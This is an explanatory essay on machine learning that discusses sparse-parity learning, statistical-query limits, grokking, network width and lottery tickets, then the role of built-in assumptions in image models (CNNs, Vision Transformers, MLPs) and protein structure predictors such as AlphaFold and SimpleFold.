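Slightly more than $n$ examples are usually enough to solve for all the unknowns by Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations together to remove one unknown at a time. Elimination takes roughly $n^3$ steps, or about a million for $n = 100$, no matter how many bits the rule uses.

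Gaussian elimination works only if the labels are correct. If 10% of them are wrong, the sum of 20 equations is wrong about 49% of the time, which makes it almost useless. In every known algorithm for learning a noisy sparse parity, the exponent of $n$ in the running time grows in proportion to $k$, according to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025). Cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the assumption that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

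The puzzle gives a small trade-off curve between knowledge and compute. For 100 bits and a rule that uses ten of them:

| What the learner knows | What remains to be done |
|---|---|
| The rule is a parity of some of the bits | Search 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets |
| It uses exactly ten bits | Search 17 trillion sets |
| Five of those ten bits | Search 58 million sets |
| The rule is a parity and every label is correct | About 1 million steps of elimination |

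Partial knowledge helps because it lowers the exponent. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses this effect to explain why hints help in training. Revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit parity to learn. With 50 input bits, that reduces the number of possible sets from 19,600 to 1,176.

### Why gradient descent gets so little signal

A neural network normally learns by gradient descent rather than by testing a list of parities. Gradient descent works well when a partly right answer scores better than a wrong one, but in a parity problem both score the same. Suppose that bits 1, 2 and 3 matter and a learner has settled on bits 1, 2 and 4. Its predictions are right only when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time. A learner that had settled on three irrelevant bits would also be right half the time.

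The signal is not quite zero. If the bits and labels are written as +1 and −1, two different parities have zero correlation, so for any function with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. With 19,600 candidates, the average squared correlation is therefore at most 1/19,600, which corresponds to a correlation of 1/140. Distinguishing an average of 1/140 from chance takes about $140^2$, or 19,600, examples. The learner therefore needs about as many examples as there are candidates, although 15 or 20 contain enough information to find the answer.

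Computer scientists make this argument precise with the statistical-query model, in which a learner can ask only for averages over the data, not individual examples, and each answer may be slightly wrong. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the size of these errors stays fixed, a learner needs on the order of $n^k$ queries to find the hidden set. A gradient is an average over examples, so gradient descent with a little noise fits this model. Gaussian elimination does not, because it combines individual examples exactly.

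*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) describes two limits of the statistical-query bound. First, the bound applies when the hidden set could be any of many, so it cannot explain why ordinary training also fails on the parity of all the bits, where there is only one candidate. Second, a sufficiently contrived network can make gradient descent carry out Gaussian elimination, though designing that network would still require knowing about Gaussian elimination.

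### Progress behind a flat error curve

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on problems with 10, 20 or 30 bits and rules that used two, three or four of them. The networks included standard two-layer designs with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, as well as single neurons with unusual wave-shaped responses that make parities easy to express. Every training step used fresh random examples. With the best learning rate, each of the 15 main designs solved each problem within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 attempts. Transformers also learned, but less reliably.

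The standard networks had no built-in preference for rules that use only a few bits, yet they learned these rules faster than rules that use more. On these small problems, the number of training steps grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent that rose with $k$. This growth is close to the slowest that the statistical-query bound allows. On larger problems, the exponent was higher.

In most runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that the network was not guessing at random until it succeeded, although the pattern looks that way. Random guessing sometimes works almost at once, but none of a million runs finished much sooner than usual. The finishing time also depended mostly on the network's starting weights and only slightly on which examples it saw.

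A single neuron can show what happens during the flat period. It has 51 input bits, each with a starting weight of 1, and it outputs their weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. The label is the product of bits 1 and 2, again written as +1 or −1. How training changes each weight depends on the average of the label times that weight's input bit, over the examples in which the neuron is active.

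For bit 1, the label times the bit is bit 2. In the examples that activate the neuron, most bits are positive, so bit 2 is slightly more likely to be positive and averages about 0.11. For an irrelevant bit, such as bit 5, this product is bits 1, 2 and 5 multiplied together, which averages about −0.002. Training therefore pushes the relevant weights more strongly from the first step. The network's accuracy barely changes until those weights have outgrown the others.

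Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, and it shrinks quickly as rules get longer. If the rule uses four of the 51 bits, even the larger average is only about 0.002 in size. Distinguishing that from chance would take hundreds of thousands of examples, and there are about 250,000 candidate sets of four bits.

Barak and colleagues varied a network's width, the number of neurons working side by side, from one to three million. Training time stopped improving at large widths. This suggests that training is not random guessing, because a network with a thousand times as many neurons would then make a thousand times as many guesses at once and finish far sooner. Extra neurons mainly prevented unusually slow runs. When fresh examples are unlimited, making the network wider is a poor substitute for training it longer.

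### Width, data, time and luck

Width matters more when examples are scarce. Edelman and colleagues studied networks that train repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, and proved a lower bound that combines four resources. Let $r$ be the number of weights, $T$ the number of training steps, $\tau$ the error in each gradient and $\delta$ a probability of success. If

$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2\delta} \leq \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k},$$

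then there is at least one hidden set for which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the training steps carry no information about the answer. The right-hand side is half the number of candidate sets. An error of $\tau$ requires about $1/\tau^2$ examples, so the bound is roughly a limit on the product of weights, steps and examples.

For 100 bits, a rule that uses ten of them, and a success rate of one half, a network with a million weights that trains for 1,000 steps on 1,000 examples falls below the bound. Ten times as many weights, steps or examples would put it above. Being above the bound does not guarantee success. For 50 bits, three of them relevant, 100 weights and 100 steps are enough to exceed the bound but far too few to learn the rule in practice.

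Edelman and colleagues also showed how width can make up for a shortage of data. In their construction, each neuron starts with nonzero weights on only $s$ randomly chosen bits. A wide enough network is likely to contain a neuron whose $s$ bits include all the relevant ones. That neuron has fewer irrelevant bits to rule out, so it needs on the order of $s^{k-1}$ examples to identify the relevant ones, compared with $n^{k-1}$ for a neuron that starts with every bit. With 100 bits, four of them relevant, about one neuron in 17 starts with all four if $s = 50$, and such a neuron needs on the order of 125,000 examples. If $s = 10$, only about one in 19,000 does, but it needs on the order of 1,000 examples.

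They then ran about 200,000 training runs with ordinary methods, on problems with 50 to 300 bits, of which the rule used three or four. They varied the network from 10 to 100,000 neurons and the data from 100 to a million examples, with 50 runs for each combination. A run succeeded if it reached a test error of 10% or less within 100,000 steps. For some amounts of data, the narrowest networks never succeeded and the widest always did. Apart from tiny differences that chance could explain, more neurons never reduced the success rate, even though wider networks can memorise more. More data sometimes did reduce it, which Edelman and colleagues could not explain.

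Training a network to solve the puzzle takes far more compute than Gaussian elimination. A network with 100 neurons and 50 inputs has about 5,000 weights, and training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example. A run that used all 100,000 steps, with 32 examples per step, would need about 100 billion operations, compared with about 125,000 for Gaussian elimination.

In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) estimate that the number of examples times the "effective width" must be about $n^{k-1}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Effective width counts how many distinct functions the neurons compute, so a thousand near-copies of one neuron count as one. By this estimate, ten times as many different neurons could make up for having a tenth of the examples. The network needs this variety only while it is learning. Once somebody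 knows the relevant bits, a number of neurons proportional to $k$ can express the rule, however large $n$ is.

Singh and colleagues proved their bounds for an idealised learner and had to assume that ordinary training gathers information in a similar way. Their experiments, on problems with at most 11 bits, broadly fit the prediction. But beyond a certain effective width, the networks fitted their training data faster without learning the rule any sooner. The researchers suspect that the output layer fits the examples before the first layer has found the relevant bits, which removes the error that would have guided the search. Edelman and colleagues did not see this drawback in wider networks, perhaps because they always used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, runs with stronger weight decay stayed closest to the predicted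 trade-off.

### Lottery tickets

Edelman and colleagues compare their lucky neurons to winning lottery tickets, a comparison Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin introduced in 2018 with the lottery-ticket hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that a large, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork whose starting weights happen to be good enough for it to learn the task nearly as well on its own. On this view, a larger network is more likely to succeed partly because it has more tickets.

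To test the idea on parity, Edelman and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons to find five relevant bits out of 50. Each neuron started with weights on two random bits. After training the network, they kept only the five neurons with the largest weights, reset those weights to their original values and trained the five alone. The small network started with a high error, so it did not already contain the answer, but it improved quickly. Most groups of five neurons with new random weights did not improve quickly.

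The number of neurons probably matters because a larger network is more likely to contain a neuron whose two starting bits are both relevant. The chance of this for any one neuron is 10 in 1,225, or about 1 in 122. For such a neuron, only three relevant bits remain to be found, which reduces the possible sets from 2.1 million to about 17,000. A network of 100 neurons has a 56% chance of containing at least one such neuron, and a network of 1,000 almost certainly does.

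Enlarging a known design can therefore be partly a search over starting weights, though not over designs. All the neurons train at once, so nobody has to identify the promising ones in advance. This explanation has limits, because the extra neurons saved little time in the experiment with unlimited fresh data. Lucky starting weights matter most when there are too few examples for an ordinary neuron to pick out the relevant bits.

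### Grokking

Longer training can also make up for a shortage of data. Barak and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on fixed sets of parity examples, varying the size of the set. The network learned the rule without much delay when it had plenty of examples, and never learned it when it had too few. With a number in between, it fitted the training examples early but did little better than chance on new ones until much later, when it learned the rule.

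Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), Alethea Power and colleagues first documented it in 2022 in tasks such as modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A typical experiment trains a small transformer on half the entries of an arithmetic table and tests it on the rest. The network can memorise the entries it has seen, but it must learn something about the arithmetic to fill in the others.

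In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) explain the delay as a race between memorising and generalising. They trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division and recorded how long each took to get unseen entries right. To time memorisation separately, they trained the same models on an equivalent amount of data with random labels, where there is no rule to learn.

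Memorising gets much faster as models grow. According to the formula that Song and Ye fitted to their results, a model that can store twice as much information as the random labels contain needs about 3,100 passes through the data to memorise them, while one that can store 20 times as much needs about 21. Generalising also gets faster, but by less. Small models therefore learned the rule at once, even when they had room to memorise everything, while larger ones memorised first and generalised later, which is called grokking. The model size at which memorising and generalising took equally long was a good predictor of where grokking began, though it was consistently somewhat off.

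Their formulas also predicted that no model size would grok consistently once the arithmetic used a prime above about 168, because the table would be too large to memorise quickly. With the primes 197 and 199, no model size they tried grokked in all ten runs.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) reproduced the delay in a model simple enough to solve with equations. Each input has one weak feature that always reveals the label and many strong features that are pure noise. One experiment used 400 examples and 360 noise features. The model quickly finds chance patterns in the noise that fit most of the training labels. It learns the useful feature much more slowly, because a weak feature has little effect on the error and so produces a small gradient.

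The model still learns the rule eventually, because 360 noise features cannot fit 400 random labels perfectly. The remaining error keeps strengthening the useful feature. If there are more noise features than examples, they can fit every label, almost no error remains to learn from, and accuracy on new examples ends up at chance. Singh and colleagues suspect something similar happens in their very wide parity networks. But Gning and Dohmatob's model already has the useful feature as an input, so it can explain slow learning but not how a network finds a hidden combination of bits.

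Grokking therefore does not prove that a network spent the delay searching for a difficult idea. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that it can happen in ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear formula, and that changing the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, weight decay is unnecessary for grokking, and too much of it prevents the model from generalising. When a network fails on new examples, training it longer may fix the problem, but choosing better settings might do the same with much less compute.

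### When the candidates multiply

Brute force works on parity as long as the rule uses only a few bits. Increasing the input from 50 bits to 100 increases the number of possible three-bit sets only about eightfold, to 161,700. A machine that checked a billion sets a second could search all 17 trillion ten-bit sets in under five hours. But if the rule used 50 of the 100 bits, there would be about $10^{29}$ sets. The same machine would need three trillion years to search them, and one a billion times faster would still need about 3,000. With clean labels, Gaussian elimination would still take only about a million steps.

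McCarthy's doubt that a billion times more computing power would be enough is therefore correct for some problems. When $k$ stays fixed, the number of candidates grows as a power of $n$, and cheaper hardware can keep the search practical for a while. When $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, the number grows exponentially, and only a better method is practical. Trained networks reach their limit much sooner than a machine that checks sets. Edelman and colleagues left rules of more than four bits out of their main experiments on fixed data because training worked on too few of them.

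Most natural problems are easier than parity because partial answers help. A program that recognises edges is already a little better at recognising cats. Edelman and colleagues cite evidence from Emmanuel Abbe and others that the time a network needs to learn a rule about bits depends mainly on the largest number of new bits it has to discover at once. Suppose that one bit affects the label by itself, a second matters in combination with the first, and a third matters in combination with both. A network can then find them one at a time, and each stage takes far less work than finding all three together. Moravec described the same saving in designs that engineers can build and test in stages.

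Edelman and colleagues also tested their findings on 16 tables of real data, covering subjects such as credit, electricity and house prices. Wider networks generally did better than narrow ones, as they had on parity, and starting each neuron with only a few inputs sometimes also helped. These results are consistent with the lottery-ticket explanation but don't establish it, since width could help for other reasons.

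They compared the networks with random forests, which average many decision trees. Each tree usually splits the data on one column at a time, an assumption that suits tables with many irrelevant columns. With all the training data, the best networks had lower error than the best forests on seven datasets, higher error on eight and the same error on one. With only 1% of the data, the forests did better on 14 of the 16, though sometimes by very little. Width helped the networks learn from small datasets, but usually not enough to make up for the forests' better starting assumption.

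## Image and protein models: removing built-in assumptions as data and compute grow

Random forests did well on small tables because their design reflects a good guess about what such tables are like. Researchers call such a guess a built-in assumption, or inductive bias. Designers put it into a model so that the model does not have to learn that structure from data. Image researchers have removed several of these assumptions from their models and measured how much more data and compute the models then need.

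### From hand-designed features to AlexNet

Until about 2012, most image recognition programs worked in two stages. A hand-written procedure summarised each part of an image, then a fairly simple learning method used the summaries to choose a label. SIFT and HoG, two popular procedures, recorded how strongly the brightness changed in each direction within small regions.

AlexNet, a convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, learned its own summaries of images. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to place each photograph in one of 1,000 categories. AlexNet missed the right category for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

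AlexNet's main ideas were old, as researchers had trained convolutional networks by gradient descent since the 1980s. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) notes that companies had put these networks to commercial use by the late 1990s. AlexNet's builders added some newer techniques, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation. Their network was also much bigger than its predecessors, with 60 million parameters, and it learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs.

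Graphics processors made that size practical. They perform the same simple operation on many numbers at once, which video games need for colouring a screen and convolutional networks need for applying a filter across an image. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in under a week on two graphics cards made for home computers. Karpathy recalled that about a year earlier, he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. For image recognition, the way to use a bigger computer turned out to be training a larger version of a known design, as long as somebody had collected enough labelled photographs.

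### What convolution assumes

AlexNet did away with hand-designed features but kept a hand-designed structure. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, describe convolution as an ordinary network layer with most of its freedom removed. Take an image of two rows and three columns, which is six numbers. An ordinary layer that computes two outputs from it has 12 weights, and training can set each of them independently. A convolution that slides a 2 × 2 filter across the same image has the weights

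$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b & 0 & c & d & 0 \\ 0 & a & b & 0 & c & d \end{pmatrix}.$$

Four of the 12 weights are always zero, and the other eight share four values. The zeros reflect an assumption that nearby pixels matter to each other more than distant ones, and the shared values reflect an assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

The reduction in weights grows quickly with image size. An ordinary layer that turns a black-and-white image of 224 × 224 pixels into another of the same size has about 2.5 billion weights, while a convolution with a 3 × 3 filter has nine.

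These assumptions suit photographs but not every kind of data. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, a convolutional network would do much worse, while an ordinary network would learn as well as before because its design does not depend on which pixels are neighbours.

### The Vision Transformer

At Google, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tested whether a network could learn this structure for itself. Their Vision Transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels and feeds them to a standard transformer as if they were words. The network can combine information from any of the squares from the first layer onwards. It also learns a set of numbers to mark each square's position, but at the start of training these numbers don't indicate which squares are neighbours. Some image structure is still built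 in, because the designers chose to cut the image into squares and parts of the network process every square with the same weights.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues first trained models on one of three labelled collections, then trained them further on ImageNet and measured how often their single best guess was right:

| Images in the first stage | Base model (86 million parameters) | Large model (307 million parameters) |
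|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

Convolutional networks did better than Vision Transformers when trained on 1.3 million images, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. With the largest collection of images, the transformers did better than the convolutional networks, and the larger transformer clearly outperformed the smaller one.

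To find how much data transformers needed to overtake convolutional networks, the researchers trained models on random subsets of the largest dataset. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than ResNet-50, a convolutional network that uses a similar amount of computation, when both were trained on 9 million images, but it did better with 90 million. A larger pair of models showed the same pattern, so for these designs the transformer moves ahead somewhere between 9 and 90 million images. However, the researchers deliberately left out measures against memorisation that might have helped the transformers on the smaller subsets.

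When data was plentiful, the transformers also needed less compute. Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimate that the transformers used a quarter to a half as much as the ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five tests. For example, a transformer reached 87.1% on ImageNet after $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP of training, while a ResNet needed $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ to reach 87.2%.

Convolution still helped small models. The researchers built hybrids that processed the image with a few convolutional stages before the transformer. One hybrid reached 84.9% with about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, while pure transformers scored slightly lower with about twice the compute. At around $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, a hybrid and a pure transformer both scored 87.1%. The compute-equivalent gain from convolution therefore fell from about two to about one as training runs grew. The gain from alpha-beta pruning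 also depends on scale, but it rises with scale.

The trained transformers had learned some of what convolution builds in. The numbers they used to represent position had become similar for neighbouring squares and for squares in the same row or column. Some parts of the early layers drew mainly on nearby squares, as a small filter does. Building rows and columns into the network in advance did not help. In one test, accuracy was 61.4% without any position information, 64.2% when the network learned positions from a numbered list, and 64.0% when the designers supplied a two-dimensional grid.

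### Convolutional networks with the same compute

It would be easy to conclude that convolution becomes a handicap once there is enough data. Smith and colleagues objected that many studies had compared Vision Transformers with the original ResNet, a design from 2015. They took NFNet, a convolutional design from 2021, and trained it on about 4 billion labelled images without changing its architecture. They then compared its ImageNet accuracy with published results for Vision Transformers:

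| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Training cost in core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 (transformer) | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 (transformer) | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 (transformer) | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The comparison is approximate because the transformers trained on a 3-billion-image version of the collection, the compute figures are estimates, and NFNet runs less efficiently on other chips. These limitations could hide a modest advantage for either design, but the results give little reason to think transformers are several times more efficient than a good convolutional network.

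*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion with ConvNeXt, another modernised convolutional network. After training on a large collection of images, ConvNeXt matched or outperformed Swin Transformers of similar size, which themselves have some focus on local regions built in. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention, the operation by which a transformer's items draw on one another. The combined networks outperformed Vision Transformers under similar conditions and matched the best purely convolutional networks.

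With enough data, convolution may no longer help image models, but it may not hurt them either. This conflicts with Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds back progress. Convolution may be an exception because its assumptions are loose and mostly true of photographs, whereas a hand-written description of an ear is narrow and often wrong.

Smith and colleagues nevertheless think their results support the bitter lesson. They conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed model", by which they mean one that can express complex functions and keeps training signals stable across its layers. Meeting that condition took years of research. At the time of the Netflix Prize, deeper networks failed to train, so nobody could have run this comparison.

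### Networks with almost no image structure

Bachmann and colleagues removed nearly all the remaining built-in assumptions about images. They used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which turn the whole image into one long list of numbers and in which every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Their largest MLP had 124 million parameters, and they ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor.

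MLPs trained only on small datasets did badly. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories, the best MLP scored 75.4% and a small ResNet scored 93.2%. When the researchers first trained an MLP on about 12 million other images, its score rose to 94.2%. In this case, the MLP made up for its lack of convolution with extra images numbering about 240 times the CIFAR-10 training set.

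The same remedy did not work on ImageNet. The pre-trained MLP scored 43.3%, compared with 69.7% for a ResNet trained only on ImageNet. Averaging the MLP's predictions over 100 random crops of each picture raised its score to 51.5%. Bachmann and colleagues inferred that the MLP had trouble finding objects away from the middle of the picture, a difficulty that convolution greatly reduces. The ResNet was also given full-size images, while the MLP's were shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The researchers conclude that scale can compensate for missing assumptions, but their evidence supports this much better for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet.

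Even the CIFAR-10 result depended on human knowledge of images. During training, the researchers randomly flipped, cropped and blended the images, which teaches a network that a shifted or mirrored cat is still a cat. Without these alterations, one MLP's score after pre-training fell from 91.5% to 69.9%, lower than that of an MLP trained only on altered CIFAR-10 images. The researchers therefore describe such alterations as an indirect way of building in assumptions.

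MLPs also make different use of extra compute. If $C$ is the compute budget, the best number of parameters $P$ and the best number of examples $N$ grew roughly as

$$P \propto C^{0.35}, \qquad N \propto C^{0.65}.$$

With 100 times more compute, an MLP should therefore be about five times larger and train on about 20 times as many images. Earlier work on transformers found exponents of about 0.5 for both model size and data, which would mean increasing each tenfold. A network with fewer built-in assumptions needs to use more of its extra compute on examples, so labelled images may run out before computing power does.

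### The compute that better methods saved

Algorithms as well as compute improved after 2012. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later designs needed to match the AlexNet they had trained themselves, which scored 79.1% on ImageNet with five guesses per image. By 2019, EfficientNet could match that score with 44 times less compute, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as many operations per pass. Over the same seven years, hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become about 11 times more efficient.

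Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas for the improvement in algorithms. Designers removed connections that contributed little, rescaled the signals between layers to keep training stable, and added shortcuts that let information skip layers. They also chose better proportions for the network's depth, width and image size. They found some designs through automated searches, so some of the improvement came from compute.

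The figure of 44 depends on how it was measured. AlexNet came within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its builders had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. A smoother schedule for reducing the step size often raised the measured efficiency of newer designs by a factor of two to four. But with a harder target, efficiency doubled at a similar rate, every 17 months rather than every 16.

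Hernandez and Brown think the factor of 44 probably understates the contribution of better ideas. They start counting with AlexNet, which could already do what no earlier system could. A full account would also include the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy by enlarging earlier methods. Nobody knows how much that would have taken, and no amount would have been enough if those methods had levelled off first. As an illustration, they suggest that enlarging DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games, to the level of AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo did.

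The first workable method can save an astronomical amount of computation over brute-force search, as Gaussian elimination did in the parity puzzle. Measurements that start from the first working system leave out these savings.

The largest AI training runs used about 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, while measured algorithmic efficiency improved 25-fold by 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiply the two to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. Compute was much the larger factor, but the calculation excludes the contribution of the ideas that made AlexNet possible.

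### Brooks's reply to Sutton

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton's essay a week after it appeared in 2019. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that successes like AlexNet had moved the need for human ingenuity elsewhere without reducing it. People had designed convolution to cope with objects appearing anywhere in a picture. Making a network learn this for itself, he wrote, would increase the computation needed for learning by "many orders of magnitude".

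People also have to choose an architecture and a training procedure for most problems, and they decide what a network will learn when they collect and label its examples. Brooks described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People don't make this error, because they know stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, and they can judge an object's true colour in different lighting. Someone could collect enough pictures to teach a network the same skill, but Brooks considered that another way of building knowledge in.

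He also objected that networks needed millions of examples where a person might need a handful, and that only very large companies could afford to train some of them. Chips were improving more slowly, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. Engineers were designing chips to save power, but this took more human analysis and tied the hardware to particular kinds of network. He concluded that researchers should compare the total cost of each approach, including the human work.

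Part of Brooks's forecast looks wrong. The Vision Transformer had to learn most of what convolution provides, yet it used less compute than the ResNets in the same study and about as much as NFNet. It needed more data to overtake the ResNets, but no more than about 70 times ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Brooks could answer that the transformer still had a built-in assumption, because it processed every square of the image with the same weights. The MLPs had almost no built-in assumptions, and the best of them was far behind a small ResNet on ImageNet.

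People still have to supply ingenuity, but less often when one design can serve many problems. Engineers designed SIFT for images alone, and it was no help with speech or translation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, however, took the transformer, which researchers had designed for translation, and applied it to images with very few changes. Peike Li makes a related point in a blog post, writing that each layer of human input "gets absorbed by the layer above". For example, learned representations replaced hand-made features, while people went on designing architectures. Li also recounts the AI researcher Shimon Whiteson's objection that attention and self-play, two of the methods that benefit most from scale, are themselves human inventions.

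This reply works better for architecture than for data, because a collection of labelled street signs helps little with diagnosing disease. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a compromise in which designers build in constraints that exclude wrong answers without excluding right ones, and leave the rest to training. Convolution seems to fit, but the commenter thought it was far from obvious how to find other such constraints.

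*The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a response to both essays, traces the dispute to a difference in goals. Early researchers chose chess because they thought playing it well would require human-like intelligence, so a program that won by other means did not meet their goal. In image recognition, the test and the goal are usually the same, so it matters less whether a network works the way people do. The taped stop sign shows that they can still differ, because a network can score well on a standard test and fail on pictures not in the test.

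### Protein folding by physics

Proteins provide a similar test in a field where people know much more about the underlying rules. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Scientists can read the amino acid sequence fairly easily, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years.

The brute-force approach is to simulate the physics. A program calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step covers only one or two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Even the fastest proteins take microseconds to fold, so simulating one fold takes around a billion steps.

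Stanford's Folding@home project divided this work among a large network of computers. According to *Introduction to Bioinformatics* (2009), the project could simulate periods thousands to millions of times longer than earlier simulations of comparable detail, although it simplified the water around the protein. In 2011, the company D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of 12 small, fast-folding proteins on a supercomputer designed for such simulations. Most proteins are larger or fold more slowly, so simulation did not become a general way to predict shapes. It remains useful for studying how proteins move, which a single predicted shape cannot show.

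### What AlphaFold built in

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. It won CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures before the organisers publish the experimental results. The network learned from known structures, but its designers also built in several ideas from biology and geometry.

One idea in AlphaFold 2 is to compare a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species, lined up position by position in a multiple sequence alignment. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often makes a matching change in the other more likely to survive. Positions that tend to change together during evolution are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

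AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, describing how they relate in space. It refines the table using groups of three, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. These triangle updates take a lot of computation, since a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries in the table and about 27 million combinations of three. The part that produces the shape treats a rotated protein as the same protein, so the network does not have to learn this from examples.

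AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped some of this structure. It reduced the processing of alignments and replaced the specialised geometry of the final stage with a more general method that starts with atoms in random positions and gradually corrects them. It learns about rotation from randomly rotated examples. But it kept the table of pairs and the triangle updates, as *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

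### SimpleFold

Wang and colleagues, at Apple, removed those as well. SimpleFold consists of standard transformer blocks and uses no alignments, table of pairs or triangle updates. For training, the researchers take a known structure $x$ and a random arrangement of atoms $\epsilon$, and mix them:

$$x_t = tx + (1-t)\epsilon.$$

The network takes the mixture and the protein's sequence as input and learns to predict $x-\epsilon$, the direction from noise to structure. To fold a new protein, it starts with random atom positions at $t=0$ and moves them along the predicted directions, with a little randomness added, until $t=1$. Image generators use much the same method, with a written description in place of the sequence.

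SimpleFold still has some knowledge of chemistry built in. It groups atoms by amino acid, limits some layers to nearby parts of the chain and takes the typical shape of each amino acid as input. Its training also rewards correct distances between neighbouring atoms.

The table compares average TM-scores, which range from 0 to 1 (a perfect match). CASP14 and CAMEO22 are both standard sets of proteins, and CASP14 is the harder test.

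| Model | Source of evolutionary information | Pair table and triangle updates | CASP14 | CAMEO22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignments | Yes | 0.845 | 0.863 |
| AlphaFlow | Alignments | Yes | 0.740 | 0.840 |
| ESMFold | Protein language model | Yes | 0.701 | 0.853 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Protein language model | No | 0.720 | 0.837 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Protein language model | No | 0.611 | 0.803 |

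A protein language model is a transformer trained on a huge number of protein sequences, as other language models are trained on text. It learns patterns that AlphaFold 2 gets by comparing related sequences, and it tends to work better for proteins with few known relatives. ESMFold and SimpleFold both use one. Their similar scores suggest that a transformer can predict structures without triangle updates and lose little accuracy, although SimpleFold was trained on many more structures.

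SimpleFold's remaining gap to AlphaFold 2 has at least two possible causes. Alignments may contain information that the language model misses. SimpleFold also learns to generate a range of plausible shapes, while usually only one counts as correct in the tests. Other researchers retrained AlphaFold 2 to generate shapes in this way, and the resulting model, AlphaFlow, scored 0.105 lower than the original on CASP14 even though it kept all the specialised parts. SimpleFold scored only 0.020 lower than AlphaFlow.

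Generating a range of shapes can help a model predict how much proteins vary in shape. Wang and colleagues compared models' predictions of this variation with physical simulations. Without training on simulations, SimpleFold reached a correlation of 0.44 with the simulated results, compared with 0.10 for AlphaFold 2. When AlphaFlow and SimpleFold were both trained on simulations, AlphaFlow was slightly ahead, at 0.48 to 0.45.

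Larger versions of SimpleFold scored higher, but the gains shrank. Increasing the model from 100 million to 360 million parameters added 0.063 to its CASP14 score, and increasing it to 3 billion added another 0.046, or about 0.015 per doubling. At that rate, matching AlphaFold 2 would take nearly a trillion parameters. This estimate is crude and probably too low, because the largest model also trained on about four times as many structures as the others.

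Most of those structures were predictions by two specialised models, AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. Wang and colleagues used those models' confidence scores to select the better predictions. Laboratory experiments supplied only about 160,000 of the roughly 9 million structures that the largest SimpleFold model trained on, or less than 2%. AlphaFold 2 and 3 also trained partly on predicted structures, but on far fewer.

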